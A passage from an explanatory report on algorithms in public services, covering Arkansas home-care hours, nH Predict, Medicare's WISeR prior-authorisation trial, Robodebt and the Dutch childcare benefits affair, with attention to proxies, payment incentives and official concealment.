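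The scheme's aim was public, and in 2018 patients on the waiting list were due to receive a letter explaining it, so the scheme as a whole was not concealed. Meredith's experience suggests, however, that the explanation did not reach everyone affected. A patient group had described the disadvantage to younger patients in advance, so it was not an unnoticed consequence, though the developers may not have recognised how large it would be.

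### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In the United States, Medicaid pays for health care for people on low incomes. Arkansas uses it to fund help with tasks such as washing and dressing for disabled people and frail older people who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses assessed how many hours of help each person in the programme for disabled adults needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then began setting the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups.

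An assessor asked each person questions, and the algorithm used the answers and the person's diagnosis to place them in a group, which determined their hours of home-based care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that most people could receive fewer than 40 hours a week. Under such a system, one different answer can move someone into another group and change their weekly hours.

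People with severe physical disabilities sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of a later ruling in the case, they alleged that the change had cut care hours by an average of 43%. A judge temporarily stopped the department from reducing the seven claimants' hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017, agreeing that the claimants faced irreparable harm and were likely to win.

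The litigation also exposed errors in the software. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the state's supplier had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. These were errors in applying the method, and would have occurred even if the groups had measured need perfectly.

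In the final ruling, in May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the method for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. The department responded with an emergency rule that would have let it continue without public notice, but Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018). The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

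According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' advocates, the simpler replacement algorithm classed 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their help before they could appeal. In 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over these cuts and to change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

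Of the three cases, Arkansas provides the clearest evidence of non-disclosure, because a court examined what the public had been told. Griffen's finding of inadequate notice does not prove that officials meant to hide anything. The case is weaker evidence that the method was a poor proxy for need. The nurses might have awarded some people too many hours, and a fall in the average cannot show whether they did without an independent assessment of what each person needed. It is also unclear whether the department wanted to reduce spending. The department says that federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

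### Whether predictions should decide who gets care

Wang and colleagues argue that one large class of algorithms has problems that better labels, longer time limits and proper notice cannot remove, although each of these would repair one of the systems above. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. The hospital's cost score fits this definition, but the Arkansas method probably does not, since it seems to have applied a fixed rule to people's current condition.

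From 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues selected eight important systems, including ImpactPro, and tested each against seven objections:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. The patients most likely to become ill may not be those whom extra nursing would help most.
- The outcome that developers can measure may differ from the one they care about, as cost differs from need.
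- The people whom the system scores may differ from those in its training data.
- Some futures are hard to predict with any method. The health technology company Epic claimed that its warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A later study found 0.63.
- Accuracy may differ between social groups, and statistical adjustments may leave the underlying inequality in place.
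- A fair appeals process takes time and staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.
- People may change their behaviour to improve their scores. Under one proposed American system for allocating kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which gave them less reason to protect their kidneys.

The researchers found full or partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They concluded that people should presume such systems illegitimate until developers show how they avoid these flaws. At present, patients and campaigners usually have to prove harm after a system is in use.

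Wang and colleagues' first objection is to an influential case for prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some policy decisions resemble the choice to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem that works this way. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the four researchers behind the umbrella argument, later helped write the audit of the cost score. They and their colleagues acknowledge there that identifying who would benefit most from extra care requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, and that hospitals avoid this by assuming that the sickest benefit most. The liver score is meant to compare each patient's future with and without treatment, but its five-year limit removes much of the information needed to do so.

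Defenders of prediction reply that people and simple rules may do worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and that written rules can be crude or favour groups with political influence. Obermeyer told Scientific American that "humans are biased, too" and that hospitals need AI to handle so much information. His audit partly supports him, because doctors who reviewed the cost score corrected very little of the disparity, while a model trained to predict illness would have corrected much more. But those doctors had already seen the algorithm's selection, so the result does not show how they would have chosen without it.

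Wang and colleagues argue that a well-designed formula, simple enough to calculate by hand, can often predict about as accurately as machine learning. Patients would find such a formula easier to understand and challenge, but it could still predict the wrong outcome. A reader commenting on Narayanan and colleagues' essay points out that the old system for allocating donor livers also relied on a statistical formula, and that any shortage requires some rule for ranking patients.

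The essay accepts much of this. It finds no obvious case for rejecting an algorithm in organ allocation, because livers are scarce, decisions are urgent and health is easier to predict than crime. *Against Predictive Optimization*, a paper by the same researchers, demands that developers justify a system before using it, which is more persuasive than its presumption that such systems are illegitimate. A patient group identified the liver score's main weakness three years before launch, when changing it would have been easier, but the scheme could begin without anyone answering the objection.

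Giving decisions back to doctors would help some patients. PSC Support calls the livers that doctors still allocate locally a lifeline for some of the people it represents, because doctors can make up for how they fare under the national score. But each of those livers could have gone to someone else, and an auditor would find it harder to check whether the doctors chose fairly, because there is no score to compare with the patients' later health.

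## Automated decisions to pay for care in Medicare

The American cost score and the British liver score rank patients for a limited number of places. By contrast, health insurers use software in deciding whether to pay for treatment that a doctor has recommended. Many require prior authorisation, which means they cover the treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. AcademyHealth (2026), a research organisation, counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, almost two for every member.

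Medicare pays private plans a monthly amount for each member that does not depend on how much care they provide, so the plans keep what they do not spend. An insurer saves money whether a refusal protects a patient from a useless operation or deprives her of a necessary one.

### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

After a stroke or a broken hip, patients often move from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how many days to pay for. naviHealth, a company that manages this stage of care for insurers, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need care. The program predicts a discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

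In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and had later narrowed the margin to 1%. They based this on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said staff risked discipline if they missed the target. For an expected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Such a target would leave staff no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, though it would leave some if it applied to an average across many patients.

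If the report is right, the managers turned a forecast into a target, which also made the forecast harder to check. When an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients leave around then, so the records seem to confirm the prediction.

UnitedHealth denied that nH Predict determines coverage. It described the program as a guide to the help a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

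In the same month, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the insurer had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the families also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those numbers, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so the insurer would keep nearly all the savings. The reversal rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

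In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years. The figures come from the insurer's own data, but they do not show that nH Predict caused the extra refusals or that the patients needed the care. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices.

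In February 2025, the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the case now concerns whether the insurer kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. An industry commentary, Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, gives 29 April 2026 as the deadline for UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict, although it seems to confuse the case's name with that of a similar suit against another insurer, Humana.

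If the families prove their case, members were misled about who decided whether to pay for their care, which is more serious than not being told about the software. The rise in refusals is documented, but the target for staff comes from STAT's reporting, and the claim that software replaced doctors' judgement is still an allegation.

### Prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and has rarely required them to ask for approval first. Some people choose it for that reason. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma, pays more for it because she did not want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies", according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

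In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS hired private companies to review requests with the help of AI, and pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

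CMS set out its reasons and the rules in the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Paying for each service rewards doctors for doing more. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit, some of which can injure patients. CMS also pointed to earlier, smaller experiments. After it required prior authorisation for several outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third between late 2019 and late 2023, to $35 million. That comparison spans the pandemic and does not show what happened to patients. An evaluation of a similar rule for routine ambulance journeys is more relevant because it covered harm to patients, and it found no increase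 in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

Under WISeR, a request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the company responsible for the state, either directly or through the contractor that handles Medicare claims there.
2. The company checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.
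3. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician.
4. The doctor can also go ahead without approval, after warning the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. If Medicare then denies the claim, the patient or doctor can appeal.

Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, argues that this leaves little real choice, because a patient could have the treatment and then have to pay for it.

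Because a clinician must be involved in any refusal, software can speed up approvals but cannot refuse anyone by itself. It still affects refusals, because it determines which requests a clinician sees and may recommend an answer. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will often overrule the software, a concern known as automation bias.

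### How many services WISeR covers

Published accounts differ on the number of services (13, 14, 15 or 41), mostly because they have different dates and count different things. CMS's June 2025 list has 15 kinds of treatment, counting two rules for skin substitutes as one. It includes steroid injections into the spine for pain, fusion of the neck bones, several implanted nerve stimulators, and knee surgery for arthritis. According to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*, a guide for medical billers, CMS delayed two of the 15 on 6 April 2026, which left 13. A health-policy website lists the two delayed treatments as deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for a narrowed spinal canal.

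The figure of 41 appears in a summary of a study of medical records, and probably counts specific procedures within the broader groups. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* refers to 14 kinds of procedure and device but doesn't list them all, so the reason for the figure of 14 is unclear.

Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by KFF, a health policy research group, which found that the services accounted for $12.3 billion of traditional Medicare's spending nationwide in 2024. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds that will not heal, made up $10.3 billion of that. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the health department's inspector general has warned of major concerns about fraud in their use. Most of the spending is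 therefore on a treatment where there are strong grounds to suspect fraud, but many of the complaints concern spinal injections, which cost Medicare far less.

### How the companies earn their fee

The aim of WISeR is to reduce unnecessary care, and the proxy that determines the companies' pay is averted spending. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that CMS calculates the fee from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". In simplified form, the formula is

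Fee = s × N × P × (1 − b) × (1 − q)

where N is the number of refusals that nobody has reversed, P is the average amount Medicare recently paid for that treatment in the region, and s is the company's share of the savings. The term b is the proportion of such claims that Medicare's contractors already refused before WISeR, and q is any cut for poor quality.

Suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a treatment that costs $2,000, and 20 of them are later approved. If its share of the savings is 20% and contractors used to refuse 3% of claims, it earns 0.2 × 80 × $2,000 × 0.97, or $31,040. It would have earned nothing if it had approved all 100 requests.

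Accounts of the real share conflict. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put it at up to 20%. A later newsletter article, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, puts it at up to 25%.

CMS built in several protections against excessive refusals. A company gets only one payment if it refuses the same request repeatedly within 120 days. CMS can hold the payment for up to a year while a doctor resubmits the request, and takes it back if an appeal succeeds. It also audits decisions and can withhold fees, require a correction plan or remove the company.

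Appeals offer limited protection because the rules allow them only after the doctor has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had it denied. A patient who cannot risk the bill will not reach that stage. Her doctor can resubmit the request, but if he gives up, the company is paid as though it had prevented waste. The formula also makes no deduction for any treatment she receives instead, such as stronger painkillers or surgery. CMS said it might track such substitutes as a measure of quality.

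The quality measures cover the speed and accuracy of decisions and include a survey of doctors and patients, which CMS may ask the companies to run themselves. According to a reporting guide that EFF later obtained, low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

A hypothetical case helps to judge whether that is enough. A company refuses 1,000 requests of equal value and earns one unit of pay for each. If it refused more requests and its quality score fell far enough for a 10% pay cut, each refusal would earn 0.9 units. The company would still earn more than before if it made at least 112 extra refusals, since 1,112 × 0.9 is about 1,001. With a 5% cut, it would need at least 53 extra refusals.

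This calculation leaves out appeals, withheld payments and the risk of removal. If half of the extra refusals were reversed, the company would need 223 of them for its savings to exceed the loss from a 10% cut. Each refusal also takes a clinician's time, whereas software can approve requests cheaply. Losing its contract would cost a company years of income, which is probably a much stronger deterrent than the quality cut. The example measures an incentive and does not show that any company acted on it.

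CMS's own actuary, the office that estimates the cost of its programmes, had warned it about this incentive. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the actuary wrote that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". If the quotation is accurate, any excess refusals would have been a foreseen consequence of the design.

### Records released through a lawsuit

EFF asked CMS for its contracts with the companies, tests of their software and audits of their decisions, and sued in March 2026 to get them. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 additional pages.

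EFF reported from the first set of records that two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, handles requests in Washington state and refused more than it approved. The figures do not show how many of the refused patients should have had the treatment. Some refusals may have been for missing paperwork, and a programme aimed at suspect services should refuse some requests. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the records contain thousands of inappropriate denials, which is a stronger claim than EFF makes. Judging whether the denials were inappropriate would require the results of CMS's audits, and Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress were still asking when the agency would release them.

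The delays are better documented. CMS had said that the companies should answer within 72 hours, but weekly reports from its contractors recorded many late answers, including one request that had waited 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for a spinal procedure. Unlike the contractors' reports, these comments came from a feedback form, which tends to attract people with complaints, so they cannot establish how common such cases were.

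Approvals could also be poor evidence of careful review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the start, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The automatic approvals protected patients from refusals by unfinished software and earned the company no fee, which counts against the idea that every company was simply trying to refuse as much as possible.

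The October records included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. According to Hanson, the agency confronted the companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. It ordered Virtix to submit a plan of correction for failing to meet the 72-hour standard. The letters are evidence that CMS was monitoring the companies and that problems were widespread enough to need its attention within weeks.

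CMS disclosed WISeR's main aim, but not its safeguards or results. It published the payment method six months before the trial began, and newspapers reported it. A patient could therefore have learned in 2025 that the reviewers would profit from refusals, but not how little a poor quality score would reduce the reviewers' pay. The contracts, the size of the payment cuts for poor quality, the actuary's warning and the record of delays became public only because of a lawsuit. EFF says that little is still known about how the software works or what data the companies used to train it.

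Mary Langley's comments in January suggest how incomplete information can affect trust. She told HPPR that she doubted "we'll get the truth or the honest results" from the trial, and expected it to spread to other treatments. The injections she had been receiving for arthritis in her shoulder are not on CMS's list, so her distrust went beyond anything WISeR had done to her. One person's account cannot show whether trust in Medicare fell.

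Her expectation had some basis. An internal planning document from June 2025 listed more urgent services, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, as possible additions in later years. But Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering changes to the list, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*.

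### Replies from CMS and the companies

CMS disputes the claim that WISeR exists to refuse care. Its head, Mehmet Oz, said before the launch that prior authorisation would make sure people got the care they needed, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". Sutton said the model "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", CBS News reported. He has also said that only a small percentage of doctors and other providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. If he is right, most of the doctors who have to fill in the forms have done nothing wrong, though the few who have could still account for a large amount of waste if they bill heavily.

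The agency and its critics also measure delay differently. CMS told members of Congress that, in early data, answers took from less than a day to about three days. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a Democratic House member, lawmakers objected that these figures seemed to cover only the time the company took to decide, not the time until the doctor received the answer. By that measure, a decision made within a day would count as quick even if it reached the clinic three weeks later. The dispute resembles the one over callbacks at Social Security, and an auditor could settle it by recording when each request left the clinic and when the answer came back.

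Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, acknowledged "an aggressive rollout". Cohere Health, which does so in Texas, said its technology was "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered contrasts this with an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Both could be true, because clinicians could have made all the refusals. Virtix and its reported owners did not respond to questions from More Perfect Union, a campaigning media organisation.

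It may matter little to a patient whether software or a clinician caused the delay. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had been getting a spinal injection every three months for several years. In February 2026, he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned that the injection now needed approval. He had to return about a month later to get it, so one treatment took ten hours of driving. A case like his can appear as an approval in the companies' figures.

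### Whether patients received less care

The first study to measure the effect on patients' treatment appeared in October 2026 as a research letter in *JAMA*. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. For example, if use of a treatment fell by 12% in the six WISeR states and rose by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the programme would be a fall of about 15%.

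They compared the six states with the rest of the country, using records from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the results for the first six months of 2026 against the previous two years:

| Service | Change in monthly visits, relative to other states | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
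| Spinal steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other targeted services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

The percentages imply that, before WISeR, the average state had about 730 monthly visits for injections in this database and about 290 for the other services. The database covers only hospitals and clinics that share their electronic records, so it doesn't count every treatment and may leave out small pain clinics.

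The researchers assumed that use in the six states would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the country. To test this, they looked at procedures that CMS had planned to include but did not. Use of these did not fall significantly, though it might have if something else had been reducing treatment in those states. This supports their conclusion, but perhaps only weakly. If these procedures were the two that CMS delayed, they are uncommon, so a moderate fall would be hard to detect.

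The effect on injections was about 21% in the first three months and 9% in the next three, according to Money Talks News. For the other services, it was 21% and then 18%. The early backlogs could explain part of the larger initial fall in injections. Doctors may also have moved some appointments up to December 2025 to avoid the new rules. The study cannot yet show whether the effect on injections will keep shrinking.

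A fall in treatment does not measure the number of wrongful refusals, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval and some patients may have decided that the injection was not worth the trouble. Ohio could provide a test, because Innovaccer planned to approve every request there at first. If use fell during that period, the paperwork and delay alone must have reduced it. Medicare would save money in such cases, but the company would earn nothing.

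The largest uncertainty is whether patients were better or worse off. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Treatment would be expected to fall whether WISeR had removed much useless care or left people in pain. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the study. One author disclosed ties to it, and the other disclosed ties to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer that has tested its own AI tool for prior authorisation.

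Research on prescription drugs shows how such a study could go further. Medicare assigns some people to drug plans at random, so those whose plan required prior authorisation for a drug were similar, on average, to those whose plan did not. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups and found that the requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the people affected took a related drug instead, and the other half took none.

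They estimated that removing these requirements would raise drug spending by $96 per person a year and save $10 in paperwork. Prior authorisation can thus save far more than it costs to administer, which supports CMS's case for trying it. But the comparison leaves out the value of the lost treatment to patients, and the policy is worthwhile only if that value is less than the $86 difference. To judge what patients lost under WISeR, researchers would need to follow the people who went without an injection and find out whether they had more pain, took more opioids or later had surgery.

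### WISeR in Congress

Opposition to WISeR has come from both parties, but not consistently. On 9 June 2026, the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee approved it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026). On 16 July, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a Democratic attempt to end the trial (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

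The committee's amendment has no effect unless it becomes part of a spending law. Congress was still working on the spending bills for the 2027 financial year in mid-November 2026, when the Senate committee released seven of them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Democrats will control the Senate in the next Congress, which makes another attempt at repeal likely. WISeR will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress or CMS stops it sooner.

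## Official inquiries into automated welfare decisions

Official inquiries can sometimes reveal what officials knew when they approved a system, because many can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Audits and lawsuits seldom reveal this. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands examined automated checks on welfare payments after governments had wrongly pursued many people for debts or fraud. Neither case involved a health measure, but both show how saving money or catching fraud can become the working objective of a service meant to support people.

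### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 and moved it to an automated online system in July 2016. The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It relied on income averaging, which estimates a person's fortnightly earnings by spreading their income evenly over a longer period. The department needed an estimate because benefits depend on fortnightly income, while the tax office mainly records annual income.

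The process had four steps:

1. The department compared the income a person had reported while on benefits with the income in their tax records.
2. If the two did not match, it wrote to the person and asked for an explanation. Proving the original report right could require payslips from up to seven years earlier.
3. If the person did not reply or had no payslips, the program spread the income in the tax records evenly across the fortnights.
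4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from the averaged income, and treated any excess payment as a debt.

Suppose a hotel keeps a casual worker on its payroll all year but has work for her only in the busy season. She claims benefits in the quiet season and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

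| Each fortnight | Busy season (13 fortnights) | Quiet season (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit based on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $150 |

She earned $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100), which is $150. The program therefore calculates that she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $4,550, although she owes nothing.

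Averaging cannot distinguish this case from that of someone who earned $800 every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and hid the earnings. That person would have the same annual income but really would owe $4,550.

The calculation was a simple fixed rule, not machine learning, and a clerk could have produced the same false debt by hand. Automation let the department apply the rule to far more people with much less checking. According to Braithwaite (2020), in *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, officials had previously looked into discrepancies and contacted employers before pursuing a debt.

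Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. The department then extended it to people whose income was not regular, so the failure resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

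The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not measure the size of the differences, but it should have ruled out averaging as the only evidence for a debt.

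### Savings as the working objective

A benefits agency should pay people what the law entitles them to and recover genuine overpayments. The amount of money it recovers is a poor measure of how accurately it pays, because collecting a false debt raises the total as much as collecting a real one.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the idea for the scheme to the department's compliance branch. Staff there were under growing pressure to carry out more checks, and officials generally saw welfare as a reliable source of savings. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, had told senior officials and the public that he intended to find savings in his area. The proposal matched that aim, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015.

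The promised savings depended on estimates of how many debts the department would find and how large they would be. Both estimates were too high. In a 2015 pilot involving 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget calculations had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. It became clear that the scheme would never reach its savings target. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) devoted a chapter to the scheme's economic costs, including the "unreality" of the projected savings and the expense of administration, inquiries and compensation. It recommended that agencies record the assumptions and data behind any savings they expect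 from such schemes.

The department could not have detected the false debts from its performance figures. It announced that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the other 20% as an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a false debt like the hotel worker's would have counted towards the 80% as a success. The department could have recalculated a sample of debts from payslips, but in the Commission's view it was so focused on savings and numbers that stopping was never an option.

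The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Braithwaite cites 470,000 demands for payment, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The 381,000 figure counts people who paid, while the 470,000 figure counts debts, so some of the difference between them may come from people who had several debts or never paid.

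### What officials concealed

The government was open about wanting to save money. What officials concealed was the method and the doubt about whether it was legal.

In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the legislation. The Law Society Journal reports that there is no evidence this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. In January 2015, however, Social Services told Human Services that the proposal conflicted with the law. A Human Services manager responded by deleting words such as "averaging" and a reference to the need for new legislation from a draft brief for Morrison.

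The version Morrison signed in February still said that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee on spending in March did not mention averaging and said that the way the department assessed income would not change. Ministers who had not followed the proposal's development were therefore likely to misunderstand what they were approving.

The Commission reached different conclusions about the people involved:

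- It found that one senior manager had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, accepted that the proposal was likely to mislead but described her failure to correct it as an oversight. The Commission concluded that she had known and stayed silent.
- Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal problem had disappeared.
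- It could not conclude that two officials who helped remove the references to averaging had intended to mislead anyone.
- It found that Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services at the time, had been entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

The concealment continued after public criticism intensified in early 2017. While Campbell was away, the acting head of the department asked for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that Campbell later ordered staff to stop work on the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that the two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, which wasted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

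People who received a debt notice could not easily discover the problem themselves. Braithwaite writes that the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt or how rough the estimate was. A tribunal routinely reduced or cancelled debts on appeal. These decisions did not alert other people to the problem because the tribunal did not publish them and the government chose not to challenge them in an open hearing on the scheme's legality.

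By July 2017, Alan Tudge, then the responsible minister, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The Commission criticised him for not ordering a comprehensive review. The department stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, when a Federal Court challenge succeeded.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

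In Australia, the calculation itself created the false debts. The Dutch Tax Authority pays childcare benefits to working parents under a system that began with a 2004 law. Software helped choose whom its staff would investigate, and strict rules then turned small mistakes into large debts.

The Dutch Tax Authority used a risk-classification model to score how likely each case was to involve a mistake or fraud. Such models learn which characteristics were common in past cases that staff considered suspicious, and give higher scores to new cases that share them. Staff then examine the high-scoring cases. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes the Dutch model as self-learning and reports that it used a second nationality as an indicator of risk. Two parents with otherwise identical claims could therefore receive different levels of scrutiny because one had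 a second nationality.

Parents then faced what critics called the all-or-nothing approach. Under this Dutch approach, a family that received €12,000 for childcare and could not document €300 of its costs could have to repay the full amount, rather than the €300 that a proportionate rule would require. A fine for fraud could be as large as the amount in dispute. Many repayment demands were for tens of thousands of euros, and simple administrative errors triggered many of them.

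Pressure for this approach came from officials' concern, by 2010, about high spending on the benefit and how easily people could abuse it. In 2013, after reports that a Bulgarian criminal organisation had exploited Dutch benefits, the government tightened enforcement sharply. Politicians wanted visible results against fraud, and full recovery made each supposed case worth far more money. This is evidence of political pressure rather than of a numerical savings target like the one in Robodebt's budget proposal.

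Drawing on a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, Bouwmeester reports that an estimated 26,000 benefit recipients were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* refers to tens of thousands of parents over a longer period, from 2004 to 2019. It adds that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Without a comparison with similar families, it is unclear how many of those children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been accused.

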